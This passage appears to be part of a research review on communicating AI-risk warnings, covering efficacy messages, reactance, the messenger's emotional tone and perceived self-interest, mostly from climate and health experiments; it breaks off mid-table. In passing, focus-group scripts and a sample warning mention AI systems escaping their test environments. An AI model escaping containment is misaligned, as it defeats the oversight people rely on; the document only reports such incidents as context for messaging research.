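Their explanation is that efficacy messages had two effects that cancelled out. People who felt more hope intended to do more, but so did people who felt more fear, and the messages tended to reduce fear among moderates. In that group, the response efficacy message raised intended activism by an estimated 0.29 points through hope and lowered it by 0.22 points through reduced fear. These estimates come from mediation analysis, so they are less certain than the finding that the messages raised hope. But they point to a difficulty for people who warn about AI, because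 a remedy that sounds too reassuring may leave people less motivated to push for it.

Conservatives responded only to the response efficacy message, which raised their hope significantly and seemed to raise their fear too. Feldman and Hart suggest that conservatives may have dismissed the threat when they read about it alone, but taken it more seriously when they also read about a policy that could work. The mention of China and India could also explain the result, and each of the two groups had only about 40 conservatives. The result could still matter for AI, because Roniger noted that Republicans already saw more risk in AI but supported regulation less. Evidence that a particular rule would work might raise their support more than another warning would.

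In a later experiment, *Is There Any Hope*, the same two researchers compared news about the causes and effects of climate change with news about actions to address it. Texts and images about action raised hope, and the texts also reduced fear and anger, generally across the political spectrum. According to a Society for Risk Analysis press release, *New Study Reveals Journalists Have a Hand in Controlling Public Engagement* (2017), hopeful news made Americans of all political views more likely to support climate policies. In the study's abstract, the claim is more cautious: the effects on policy support were indirect, working through emotions.

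In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. They randomly assigned people to one of 11 interventions that behavioural scientists had proposed, or to a control group that read a literary passage. They then measured belief in climate change, support for policies such as carbon taxes, willingness to share climate information on social media, and work on a tedious number-checking task that funded tree planting.

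Writing a letter for a child to read in the future raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In the letter, people described what they were doing about climate change. An intervention about effective collective action also raised policy support, but mainly among people who already believed moderately or strongly in climate change.

A "doom and gloom" message raised willingness to share information by 12.1%, more than any other intervention, and even sceptics became more willing to share. But it lowered policy support among people whose initial belief in climate change was low to moderate, and it reduced the number of trees that people earned. A campaign that judges its warnings by how widely people share them could therefore choose messages that reduce sceptics' support for the policy.

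The drop in tree planting is hard to interpret because the interventions that reduced it also took the longest to complete, and participants may have run out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some interventions still reduced tree planting, while five others now increased it. Vlasceanu and colleagues also suggest that messages about severe harm might make planting trees seem futile. The effects on policy support may have been small because average support was already 72 out of 100.

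The format of a hopeful message may also matter. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, people read letters written by AI in the voice of a future person or child, instead of writing letters themselves. Support for climate policy, both overall and for each of the eight policies, was no higher than after a factual report. Writing may work better because it makes people think about what they can do, though the two studies differed in too many ways to be sure.

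### What makes an efficacy statement credible

"We can still get this right" is a weak efficacy statement because it leaves out who would do what. For *UK Compass*, researchers played recordings of five policy messages while listeners turned a dial from 0 to 100 to rate how persuasive each moment was. The messages that scored highest named a specific actor, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. Messages with a positive vision but no named actor or concrete plan did well at first, then collapsed when people had time to reflect.

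One of the five messages proposed giving the UK's AI Security Institute legal independence and the power to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems. The researchers had sorted the public into six groups by attitude to AI. When the recording reached this proposal, scores rose by 11 to 18 points in every group within about 12 seconds, and the gap between the most and least persuaded groups narrowed from 8.1 points to 2.7. The message's final score was 72.2.

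A message about runaway risks, which called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, scored 66.1, the lowest of the five. Its remedy was vaguer, but the danger it described was also more distant, and some focus group participants dismissed that danger as scaremongering. So the comparison can't separate the effect of a concrete remedy from the effect of the topic. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) attributes the low score to the topic and argues that talking directly about existential risk will not build the public movement that AI policy needs.

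A credible statement about a remedy has to answer people's doubts about it. In the focus groups run by Engagious, conservatives distrusted bureaucracy. They accepted specific measures, such as a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, grudgingly, but more readily than "more regulation". Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or government to enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men worried that American rules would do nothing to restrain China, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement. A promise of tougher testing would not reassure these last two groups. The liberals would need to know about inspections and penalties, and the conservative men about how the rules would bind other countries.

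Evidence that the measure works is probably the hardest part to supply for AI. The response efficacy message about the EPA rule could cite a government agency's estimates of how the rule would affect temperatures and sea levels. Regulators of advanced AI have no comparable record, but they could borrow one from another industry. A senior engineer in one of the *UK Compass* focus groups did this when he argued for mandatory tests, public reports of incidents and the power to withdraw a system after verified harm. His proposal is closer to aviation safety than to a financial audit. Aviation's safety record might persuade people that similar rules would work for AI, or they might decide that chatbots and planes are too different to compare.

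## Reactance and other ways of resisting a warning

A warning can describe a real danger and a believable remedy and still provoke reactance, because people feel they are being told what to think or do. Nearly all the experiments on reactance concern health or climate, and most compare forceful with mild wording, so they are better evidence about the effects of commands than the effects of fear.

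### Brehm's theory

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance in 1966. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four steps. The paper gives the example of a rise in the legal drinking age from 18 to 21, after which underage college students drank more.

1. People believe they have a freedom. They must know about it and feel able to use it, as 19-year-old students did when they could drink legally.
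2. Something removes the freedom or threatens it. A ban removes it, while an attempt at persuasion only threatens it.
3. People enter a state of reactance, which motivates them to get the freedom back. The state is stronger when the freedom matters more to them, the threat is more severe or the intent to persuade is more obvious.
4. They try to restore the freedom. The direct way is to do the forbidden thing. Otherwise they may watch friends do it, come to like it more, deny the danger or attack the person who made the threat.

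The indirect responses probably matter most for AI. Anyone can decide that the danger is exaggerated or that the person warning about it is a fraud, while few people could defy the warning by building a dangerous model.

### Measuring reactance

Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance directly, so for decades researchers inferred it from its supposed effects. Reynolds-Tylus (2019) writes in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* that they too often blamed reactance when a message failed.

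In 2005 the communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen ran two experiments, one on flossing and one on student drinking, with messages that threatened people's freedom either strongly or weakly. They tested whether reactance is best described as anger, as counter-arguing, as two separate reactions, or as a single state in which anger and negative thoughts are inseparable. The single-state description fitted the data best on both topics, with anger and negative thoughts contributing about equally.

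Dillard and Shen measured anger by asking people how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated the message had made them feel, from 0 (none of this feeling) to 4 (a great deal). They measured negative thoughts by asking people to write down whatever had gone through their minds and having assistants count the relevant thoughts that were negative. Researchers also ask whether people felt a threat to their freedom, using statements such as "The message tried to make a decision for me", because a message can annoy people for unrelated reasons, such as bad grammar or an ugly font.

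The communication researcher Stephen Rains pooled 20 studies with 4,942 participants in a 2013 meta-analysis, and the model that treats reactance as a single state of anger and negative thoughts again fitted best. This is good evidence that the two go together, though it doesn't show what caused them.

The anger questions don't cover whom people are angry with, so someone furious with an AI company could score as high as someone who resents the warning. A study of AI warnings would need the questions about freedom, and preferably one about the target of the anger, to tell the two apart.

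### Wording that raises reactance

*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a set of meta-analyses covering 33 studies, found that language that threatened people's freedom more strongly produced more reactance, with a correlation of 0.20, or a Cohen's d of about 0.4. Angrier people were less persuaded (−0.23), and so were people with more negative thoughts (−0.18).

Forceful wording probably makes a message only slightly less persuasive on average. The correlation between such wording and anger was 0.21, and multiplying it by −0.23 gives about −0.05, a rough estimate of how much persuasion a message loses by making people angry. Some audiences may react much more strongly, though. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025, *Words that trigger*) pooled 35 health studies with 10,658 participants and found that results varied widely, partly with age and gender.

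Ma and colleagues also classified the wording used in the experiments. Petrova (2026) explains in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* that forceful messages contained commands such as "must", absolute claims, exclamation marks or statements that the reader had no choice, while milder ones used words such as "could" and "consider". The number of forceful features did not predict how threatened people felt, so deleting one "must" may not achieve much.

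Absolute claims can persuade people and annoy them at the same time. Rohde, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Message reactance as a mediator of effects of alcohol and cancer risk*, randomly assigned 799 US adults to messages with or without the word "may", such as "Drinking alcohol may cause cancer" and "Drinking alcohol causes cancer". On five-point scales, the more certain wording raised reactance by 0.27 points and perceived cancer risk by 0.24 points. Their mediation analysis suggests that perceived risk would have risen by 0.37 points without the reactance, which reduced the effect by about a third.

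People who warn about AI face a similar trade-off when they choose between "will" and "could". They have less justification for "will" than people who warn about alcohol, because scientists have established that alcohol causes cancer, but nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

Signs of manipulation can also raise reactance. In *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action*, people who believed a disaster image was a photograph rated the threat to their freedom 0.33 points higher than the control group did. The increase was 0.68 among people who suspected that AI had made the image or weren't sure, and 0.60 among people who saw it labelled as AI-made. Both of these groups also trusted the source about 0.6 points less. The result for labelled images is more reliable, because people who suspect a fake may differ in other ways from those who don't.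 Campaigns that use AI-made pictures to warn about AI probably run the same risk.

Resistance also depends on whom a message asks to change. For *Is it Up to Me or Them?*, Bilfinger, Brummernhenrich and Jucks (2023) gave 623 people an article about transport and climate change that recommended changing either personal behaviour or policy. Readers of the personal version felt a greater threat to their freedom, argued back more and supported the recommendations less. Controlling language increased the perceived threat in both versions.

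In *The effects of fear appeals on reactance in climate change communication* (2024), Bilfinger and colleagues then varied how threatening the message was. The more threatening version raised fear, and appeals to individuals again raised reactance. They found no significant interaction between the two, so there is no sign that fear made the personal appeals more irritating, although the experiment might have missed a small effect.

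Personal appeals also lowered ratings of the expertise, integrity and benevolence of both scientists and activists in a 2026 experiment by Bilfinger and colleagues, according to Climate Matters' *When communication meets reactance*. This is fairly good news for people who warn about AI, since they mostly ask for laws instead of making personal appeals.

### Wording that lowers it

The simplest remedy for reactance is to tell people that the choice is theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which a short reminder of this at the end of a health message made the message less threatening. Later experiments found that such reminders can fail or even backfire when the rest of the message is already mild. Perhaps readers who felt no pressure wonder why they are being told they can choose. Offering more than one way to comply also helps. People showed less reactance to advice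 on preventing skin cancer when they could choose between sunscreen and protective clothing.

Stories can make the intent to persuade less obvious. In a 2010 experiment that Rosenberg and colleagues also describe, a television drama about teenage pregnancy seemed less like persuasion than a news broadcast did, and it raised women's intentions to practise safe sex. Humour is riskier. In *Two Sides of the Same Quip*, jokes in vaccination messages reduced reactance to the extent that people found them funny, but raised it in other ways.

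Stressing what people gain by acting, as Climate Matters recommends, seems to do little to reduce reactance. In the pooled studies, messages about gains produced almost the same reactance as messages about losses (a correlation of −0.02).

The evidence on acknowledging objections is mixed. Campaigns against binge drinking provoked less reactance when people were told in advance that the message might make them feel pressured, but Rosenberg and colleagues call results of this kind inconsistent. In its second round of focus groups, Engagious used a script acknowledging that AI risk sounds like science fiction. That script also introduced the escaped OpenAI model, so it is unclear from these groups whether the acknowledgment helped.

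A debate can also raise concern. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a Harvard event that combined a talk with a two-sided conversation. The audience's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe, if AI develops unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. However, the attendees had chosen to come, and the study had no comparison group.

In a survey, the research group AI Impacts showed about 570 people arguments for AI risk. According to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, people who also saw counterarguments lowered their estimate of existential risk more often than they raised it. Without the counterarguments, estimates rose by 1.3% on average. Acknowledging an objection may make a messenger seem fairer, but leaving it unanswered gives readers a reason to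 doubt the warning.

### Avoidance, fatalism, fatigue and disbelief

People can reject a warning without feeling that it threatens their freedom. Reactance and other forms of resistance can look the same to an observer, since any of them can end with someone closing the page, but they probably need different remedies.

| Reaction | What someone might think | What might help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reactance | "Don't tell me what to do" | Milder wording and a real choice |
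| Avoidance | "I'd rather not think about it" | A way to reduce the danger, less frightening detail |
| Fatalism | "It will happen whatever we do" | Evidence that similar efforts have worked |
| Message fatigue | "Not this again" | Fewer messages or new information |
| Disbelief | "That only happens in films" | Evidence, such as a real incident |

Avoidance is one form of what Witte called fear control. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* proposes that people avoid the subject of extinction because they avoid thinking about death. In its message test with 1,063 respondents, messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about risks to jobs and children did best. But the ranking would have been the same if people didn't believe extinction was a real danger.

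Fatalism can follow from reactance. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that people who try and fail to regain a freedom may stop feeling reactance and accept defeat, a state known as learned helplessness. People are more motivated to restore a freedom when the task looks moderately difficult than when it looks impossible. A low reactance score is therefore not always a good sign. Someone convinced that nobody can restrain AI companies might read a forceful warning without annoyance and then do nothing.

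Fatigue comes from hearing similar messages too often, and it may cause reactance as well as boredom. *Unintended Effects of Risk Communication* treats fatigue as a possible cause of reactance in a survey of 507 Italian adults. Siegel and Rosenberg describe a "reactive spiral", in which one irritating message makes people more sensitive to the next. But in experiments on the "reactance decoy", people vented their irritation on a first message and resisted the second less. It is unknown which of these happens to people who see several AI warnings in a week.

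Disbelief is the hardest to separate from reactance, because some questionnaires mix the two. Rohde and colleagues measured reactance with three statements, including "The health effect in this message is overblown". A calm reader who doubts the evidence would agree with that statement.

Polite wording won't convince someone who thinks a claim is false. Engagious first tested the claim that AI is making people dumber, which did poorly because AI users didn't think it was making *them* dumber. The claim that AI is dehumanizing scored much better.

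*Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* lists concern about deception as a motive for resistance, separate from threats to freedom and reluctance to change. Readers with this concern want to know what the messenger is hiding, and gentler wording might even make them more suspicious.

### Which freedom does an AI warning threaten?

No published experiment appears to have measured reactance to a warning about AI, though researchers have measured reactance to AI itself. *How Autonomy of Artificial Intelligence Technology and User Agency Influence AI Perceptions*, a survey of 297 people by Oh, Nah and Yang, found that those who saw their AI applications as more autonomous felt a greater threat to their freedom. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) examines reactance to chatbots' feedback. Any claim about reactance to AI warnings is therefore inferred from research on other subjects.

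A warning might threaten people's freedom to use AI products. A campaign that told people to give up chatbots would resemble the personal appeals in the climate experiments, and would probably annoy the people who rely on chatbots most. A campaign for safety tests on new models would ask users to give up much less.

The second is the freedom to do business without regulators. Most people have never thought of training an advanced model as something they could do, so according to Brehm's theory a rule against doing it carelessly takes no freedom from them. They can still feel reactance on behalf of others, and some may expect one rule to lead to many more. *When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025) reports two experiments on environmental appeals, with 240 and 259 participants, in which conservatives felt more threatened than liberals by every message. This fits the focus groups in which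 conservatives disliked the concept of "more regulation".

Opposition of this kind may fade once a rule exists. In surveys of 49,674 people and six experiments with 4,629 participants, Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025), in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, found that people showed more reactance to planned rules than to rules already in force, because before a rule starts they think more about what they personally will lose. Examples in Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025) include smoking bans, seatbelt laws and speed limits. Stressing the benefits to society beforehand reduced the reactance. Polls about proposed AI laws may therefore overstate how much people would resent living under them, although the benefits of an AI rule would be harder to see than the cleaner air that follows a smoking ban.

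The third is the freedom to make up one's own mind, which every reader has and any attempt at persuasion can threaten. This freedom probably matters most for warnings about extinction, because accepting one means believing a startling claim that readers can't check for themselves.

A campaign can also use reactance to its advantage. The "Truth" campaign in Florida portrayed the tobacco industry as manipulative, so that not smoking became a way to assert independence. An AI campaign could point out that a few companies are making decisions for everyone without asking. But this message invites anger at companies, and would suit an outside critic much better than an executive.

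### One warning in two versions

The following invented warning breaks most of the advice above:

> Advanced AI will destroy humanity unless the government makes safety tests mandatory. Only a fool would call this science fiction. You must write to your representative today!

A version less likely to provoke reactance might read:

> Advanced AI could destroy humanity, and mandatory safety tests would make that less likely. This may sound like science fiction, but AI systems have already escaped their test environments. If that worries you, you could write to your representative or sign a petition.

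"Will" becomes "could", which is more accurate and less annoying. Judging by the alcohol experiment, it may also make the danger seem smaller.

The second version drops the insult, because insults attack the reader's freedom to disagree, and instead admits the objection and answers it with an incident. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which adolescents reported lower intentions to use cannabis after messages such as "It's your health, your body, your brain" than after "Only complete idiots would do drugs". The sentence about the incident addresses disbelief as much as reactance, so an experimenter testing only the wording would have to include the incident in both versions.

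The second version changes "you must" to "you could" and gives the reader two ways to act instead of one. It also drops the exclamation mark and the deadline, which makes it somewhat less urgent, a drawback if a vote is close. It does not end with "the choice is yours" because the text is already mild enough that this reminder could backfire.

The word "mandatory" stays in both versions of the warning because the requirement applies to companies, not the reader. Replacing it with "voluntary" might irritate a few people less, but it would change the policy the warning promotes.

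## The emotion the messenger shows

The same warning can leave very different impressions depending on whether the speaker sounds frightened, calm, angry or excited. Psychologists have mostly studied this in negotiations, workplaces and health advice, so applying their findings to warnings about AI takes some guesswork.

### Emotions as social information

The psychologist Gerben van Kleef explains these effects with a theory called emotions as social information. In *Emotions as agents of social influence* (van Kleef, 2017), he gives the example of someone who arrives 30 minutes late to a meeting and finds a colleague angry. The latecomer may make an inference, working out that the delay caused the anger, and apologise. Or the latecomer may have an affective reaction, feeling upset, disliking the colleague and avoiding meeting them again. Another affective reaction is emotional contagion,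 in which people catch the emotion that someone else shows.

Observers can infer a person's situation from the emotion that person shows because emotions have typical causes. People become frightened when they see a threat, angry when they blame someone for blocking their goals, and happy when things are going well.

Van Kleef describes an experiment in which emotional contagion and inference should have had opposite effects. Participants read a broadcasting insider's reaction to plans to cancel *Lingo*, a Dutch television show. The content was always the same, but the insider sounded sad, happy or neutral. Participants liked the show considerably more after the sad reaction than after the happy one. Contagion should have produced the opposite result, because people who catch a good mood tend to judge things more favourably. Participants probably inferred from the sadness that the show was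 worth keeping. In a related experiment, a speaker's sadness or happiness stopped affecting participants' attitudes when the researchers overloaded their attention.

When someone warns about AI, listeners may draw conclusions from the speaker's emotion and may also catch the emotion themselves. These two effects sometimes reinforce each other. An alarmed speaker suggests that the danger is real and may also frighten the listener directly. With an angry speaker, the effects may conflict. The listener may infer that someone has done something seriously wrong but may also become angry, and Lerner and Keltner found that angry people tend to see less risk.

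According to the theory, people rely more on inference when they have the time and motivation to think and when the emotion seems appropriate. They rely more on their affective reactions when they are distracted or find the emotion out of place. If someone laughs out loud at a funeral, the other mourners may wonder why, but mostly they will be appalled. Someone who sees a ten-second clip of an AI executive's interview on their phone will therefore probably rely more on a gut reaction than someone who watches the whole interview.

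### Excitement, calm, alarm and anger

The table applies the theory to a speaker describing a danger. Its entries are predictions, most of them untested for AI.

| Tone | Severity of the danger | Competence | Honesty | Motive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Excitement | Mild, since the speaker seems pleased | Knows the subject well, or is carried away | Sincere about the technology, less so about the danger | To promote something |
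| Calm | Manageable, or perhaps not real | In command of the facts | Sincere if the danger is moderate, doubtful if it is extreme | To inform |
| Alarm | Serious and urgent | Close to the facts, or overwhelmed by them | Sincere, unless it looks staged | To get help |
| Anger | Serious, and somebody's fault | Confident | Sincere but one-sided | To win a fight |

Alarm is probably the easiest emotion to read. *The Social Effects of Emotions* (van Kleef and Côté, 2021), a review of the field, describes fear, worry and sadness as calls for help, and people who show them often get it. But observers also see frightened or sad people as less dominant. Observers thought distressed people more competent if those people described their distress as passion, so an AI researcher whose voice shakes might benefit from saying how much she cares about the subject.

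Anger has a more mixed record. Negotiators make larger concessions to angry opponents because those opponents seem tough, but observers tend to associate anger with self-interest and disgust with moral concern. In one scenario that van Kleef describes, people imagined giving a charity collector 50 cents and then saw his face. Those who saw disappointment were willing to more than double their donation, while several who saw anger wanted their money back. The effect of anger also depends on who expresses it. Van Kleef and Côté report that in a study of jury decisions, anger made white men more persuasive, but participants discredited angry women and African Americans as "emotional".

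Calm may work less well than it first seems, because listeners could reason that anyone who truly expected a catastrophe would sound worried. The best evidence favors mild, visible concern. According to *Presidential speechmaking style* (2016), Bucy and colleagues found that viewers of leaders in a crisis see intense smiling as less credible and trustworthy than mild negative expressions. Similarly, basketball teams played better after moderately angry halftime speeches than after furious ones.

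The messenger's emotion has to look real, whatever the tone. People trust and cooperate less with those who fake a smile or anger, so a calm speaker who puts on a frightened voice for television risks losing the audience's trust.

### Experts who sound enthusiastic or hostile

The most detailed experiment on experts' tone involved AI, though not a warning about it. König and Jucks (2019), in *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information*, gave 270 German students an online health forum post in which a man explained brain imaging and described a study where algorithms used people's brain activity to identify what they were looking at. He introduced himself as either a university scientist or a lobbyist for the imaging industry. Half the posts also included enthusiastic remarks, such as that the topic was fascinating or that a result was "simply groundbreaking".

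The enthusiasm hurt, though König and Jucks had expected it to help, especially for the scientist. The table shows average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7, with effect sizes calculated from their reported averages and standard deviations.

| Rating | Neutral wording | Enthusiastic wording | Cohen's d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credibility of the information | 5.11 | 4.48 | −0.55 |
| Manipulativeness | 2.70 | 3.85 | +0.96 |
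| Expertise | 5.44 | 4.90 | −0.49 |
| Integrity of the scientist | 4.79 | 4.28 | −0.58 |
| Integrity of the lobbyist | 4.54 | 4.55 | +0.01 |
| Benevolence of the scientist | 4.50 | 3.93 | −0.63 |
| Benevolence of the lobbyist | 4.31 | 4.26 | −0.05 |

The effect on manipulativeness is large. The enthusiastic scientist also scored lower on integrity and benevolence than the enthusiastic lobbyist. König and Jucks suggest that people expect scientists to be objective, so enthusiasm seems out of character for scientists but not for lobbyists. If that is right, a research director at an AI company might lose more trust by sounding excited than a company spokesperson would.

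The employer made little difference by itself. Participants thought the lobbyist slightly more manipulative than the scientist (3.44 vs. 3.13), but no less expert, honest or believable on average. The post mentioned the employer only once, at the top, and 14% of participants couldn't recall it afterwards.

The study has other limits. About three quarters of the participants were women, nearly all were young, and König and Jucks note that Americans may be more used to emotional debate than Germans. The enthusiastic post was also longer, because it added remarks to the neutral text. But a follow-up experiment, *Effects of Positive Language and Profession on Trustworthiness and Credibility*, had similar results. Participants found the writer of health advice more manipulative, less sincere and less benevolent when he used positive wording, and they found his claims less credible. His employer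 had no significant effect.

Hostile wording can also damage a speaker's credibility. König and Jucks (2019), in *Hot topics in science communication*, again compared a scientist with a lobbyist, this time in a scientific debate where the speaker's language was either neutral or aggressive. An aggressive speaker might refer to "really dumb" methodological mistakes, for example, and a neutral one just to methodological mistakes. Participants found the aggressive speaker less trustworthy and his information less credible. In *Keep Calm in Heated Debates* (2021), 222 participants gave experts lower ratings for expertise, integrity and benevolence when the debate was uncivil.

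These experiments mainly measured opinions of the speaker. Hostility seems to affect opinions about the subject much less. In *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, researchers showed Americans neutral or hostile replies to misinformation about vaccines and genetically modified food. Neutral replies worked better than hostile ones in only two of six comparisons, and the average difference was small to trivial. Hostile replies worked better than no reply in five of six.

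Climate research has found similar results. In *Emotional researchers or emotional audiences*, a nationally representative sample of 2,046 people read about researchers who were angry, sad or unemotional. They trusted information from the angry researchers less, but the effect was very small and did not appear in a second study with 1,219 people. The participants' own feelings mattered far more, and those who were angrier or sadder about the climate trusted the researchers more. In *Narratives of Hope and Concern* (2025), an experiment with 882 Americans, climate scientists' credibility did not depend on whether they sounded hopeful or concerned.

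Neuroscience News' *Stoic Arguments Change More Minds Than Emotional Pleas* reports on six experiments by Talbot Andrews, a political scientist at Cornell University, with nearly 6,400 people. People liked emotional speakers less, but this did not make them care less about climate change.

Sounding upset mainly harms the speaker's reputation. A stranger who warns about AI once may therefore lose little by it, while an AI insider who wants to advise a government for years has more to lose.

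### Emotional posts about AI

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise and emotion*, came closest to testing the tone of AI's critics. They showed 102 students in China a set of 24 invented posts, all negative about AI, in the style of the Chinese social media platform Weibo. Half the posts had strongly emotional wording and half had milder wording. Half appeared to come from experts, including executives of leading AI companies. Every student saw all four combinations of expertise and emotion.

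After each post, students answered questions about AI on seven-point scales. The emotional posts made them more anxious about AI, by 0.71 points when the author was not an expert and by 1.05 points when the author was. Experts caused less anxiety than non-experts when the wording was mild, but not when it was emotional.

The emotional posts also made AI seem more useful (4.83 vs. 4.52) and slightly easier to use (3.95 vs. 3.79). Criticism from experts made it seem more useful than criticism from non-experts did (4.77 vs. 4.58). Liu and colleagues suggest that the students distrusted experts and reacted against what they said. A dramatic complaint may also make a technology sound powerful. If so, a frightening warning could work partly as an advertisement, and some critics already suspect AI companies of using warnings this way. The differences are small, though, and the study had no group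 that read neutral posts or no posts, so we can't tell whether the criticism made AI seem more useful than it had before.

The experiment is weak evidence about warnings for several other reasons:

- The sample was small, and all of it came from universities.
- Liu and colleagues did not measure trust in the authors or support for any policy.
- ChatGPT wrote the posts, and the emotional ones were different posts rather than reworded versions of the mild ones. Each author also had their own posts, so experts and non-experts seem to have made different complaints.
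- The analysis of anxiety treated about 2,400 answers as if each came from a different person, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

### Sounding excited about a deadly technology

An AI insider may sound thrilled about the technology and say in the same interview that it could kill everyone. Research supports two opposite predictions about how audiences would react.

One prediction is that listeners will distrust a speaker who sounds excited while warning of danger. They would infer that she doesn't really believe the warning, or that she stands to gain from the technology and doesn't much care who gets hurt. In the forum experiment, the enthusiastic scientist seemed manipulative to participants even though he was only describing brain scans.

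Ames and Johar (2009), in *I'll Know What You're Like When I See How You Feel*, tested how people judge someone who looks pleased while causing harm. They gave 91 people short scenes with photographs, including one in which a manager knocks coffee over her assistant and then smiles, grimaces or shows no emotion. People judged those who smiled to have worse intentions than those who grimaced (d = 0.46) and formed a worse overall impression of them (d = 0.51). Only the grimace clearly differed from a neutral face, softening people's impressions (d = 0.60). So looking troubled may help an AI insider more than looking pleased hurts her.

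Kalokerinos, Greenaway and Casey (2017), in *Context shapes social judgments of positive emotion suppression and expression*, ran six experiments with 1,621 people in total. Participants judged people who showed positive emotion in a negative situation as less appropriate, and evaluated them less favourably, than people who hid it, even when participants knew that the people hiding it felt positive. An AI insider might therefore do better to speak soberly about catastrophe even if everyone knows she loves her work.

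The rival prediction is that excitement makes the warning more believable. An enthusiast is hard to dismiss as someone who dislikes technology, and her excitement suggests that she knows AI from the inside. Van Kleef and Côté report that people gave more status to those who expressed passion than to those who were neutral. Excitement may also do an AI insider little harm because audiences already expect it, as they apparently did with the lobbyist. If she hid it badly, they might suspect her of hiding something else.

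Overall, the evidence favours the first prediction, but no published experiment appears to have tested someone warning about a technology she is excited about. The people in Ames and Johar's scenes were causing harm, whereas a person who gives a warning appears to be trying to prevent it.

Much may depend on what the audience thinks the excitement is about. Ames and Johar argue that people assume an emotion is about something and use it to infer the person's intentions. Listeners can easily tell what excites a speaker who sounds excited about new medicines and then turns grave when she gets to the danger. If she sounds excited throughout, they have to guess, and some will conclude that she finds the danger exciting.

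The effect of tone may also fade. In a second experiment with 145 people, Ames and Johar showed five scenes of the same helpful colleague. After the first scene, people had a better impression of him if he looked happy than if he looked neutral (5.37 vs. 4.73 out of 7). After the fifth, the difference had disappeared (6.06 vs. 6.12). People who have followed an AI executive for years may likewise pay more attention to what the company does than to the executive's tone.

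### An experiment that could settle it

A proper test would keep the words the same and vary the tone and the employer independently. The text would have to make both excitement and alarm plausible, such as this invented one:

> AI could soon design medicines that no human would ever have found. It could also become impossible to control, and that could kill everyone on Earth. Nobody yet knows how to prevent it. Governments should require safety tests before companies release their most powerful systems.

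An actor would record this three times, sounding excited, calm and alarmed. Anger is better left for another study, because the text doesn't blame anyone. A caption would introduce the speaker as either a research director at an AI company or a professor of computer science, with the same qualifications and years of experience in both versions. Researchers would need several actors, both men and women, and preferably two or three scripts, so that the result didn't depend on one face or one paragraph. A control group would watch a video unrelated to AI.

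Participants would rate the danger, the speaker's expertise, integrity and benevolence, and how much they think the speaker stands to gain. They would also say whether they support mandatory tests and a pause in development, and could sign a real petition. To check the manipulations, they would rate how excited or alarmed the speaker sounded and try to recall the speaker's employer.

The sample has to be large because the most interesting question is whether tone matters more for one employer than for the other. For an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

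n = 31.4 / δ²

where δ is the gap between the two tone effects in standard deviations. In the forum experiment, enthusiasm lowered the scientist's integrity rating by 0.51 points and raised the lobbyist's by 0.01, which makes δ about 0.54. Detecting a gap of that size takes about 108 people per group. König and Jucks had about 67, which gave them roughly a 60% chance.

Small studies that find an effect also tend to overestimate it, so it would be safer to plan for a δ of about 0.25. That takes about 500 people per group, or 3,000 for the six combinations of tone and employer, plus 500 for the control group. With 1,000 people hearing each tone, the experiment could also detect a difference in policy support of about 0.13 standard deviations between two tones.

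If listeners take excitement as a sign of hidden gain, the excited director should score lower on integrity than the calm one, and excitement should lower her score more than it lowers the professor's. If they take it as a sign of candour and knowledge, she should score at least as high as the calm director, and listeners should take the danger just as seriously. The forum experiment suggests that excitement may instead lower the professor's score more, because people don't expect a professor to sound like a salesman.

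## Perceived self-interest of the messenger

People deciding whether to believe a warning often ask what the messenger stands to gain from it. Psychologists have studied this since at least the 1960s, mostly by comparing people who argue for what would benefit them with people who argue for the opposite. The question is unusually hard to answer for AI, because a chief executive who says that AI could kill everyone might attract investors, regulators or both.

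### Arguing against one's own interest

In a 1966 study by the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a criminal and a prosecutor each argued for giving courts either more power or less. The criminal had little effect when he argued for weaker courts, but when he argued for stronger ones, which could only hurt him, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor. People could be persuaded without admiring him, as long as they wondered why he would say such a thing if he didn't believe it. A textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly uses the study to argue more broadly that people seem more trustworthy when they have nothing to gain.

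Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken looked more closely at this reasoning in 1978, in an experiment that Wood (1978) describes in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Participants read about a town whose main industry was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal quickly and risk financial trouble, or slowly and risk ruining the river permanently. A lawyer running for mayor then gave a speech in favour of the quick change.

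The speech always took the same side, but the researchers varied two facts about it. The lawyer had previously been affiliated with either industrial or environmental interests, and he was speaking either to company workers or to environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism. These facts gave participants two different reasons to doubt him:

- **Knowledge bias** is the suspicion that a messenger sincerely believes something false, because his background has given him a slanted picture of the facts.
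- **Reporting bias** is the suspicion that a messenger is not telling people what he really thinks, because of pressure from his situation.

Participants judged the environmental lawyer sincere but found him less persuasive than the industry lawyer, because they thought his background had distorted his view. When the lawyer told environmentalists what they wanted to hear, participants judged him insincere and found him less persuasive than when he said the same thing to company workers.

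The table applies the distinction to AI, with invented examples.

| | Knowledge bias | Reporting bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
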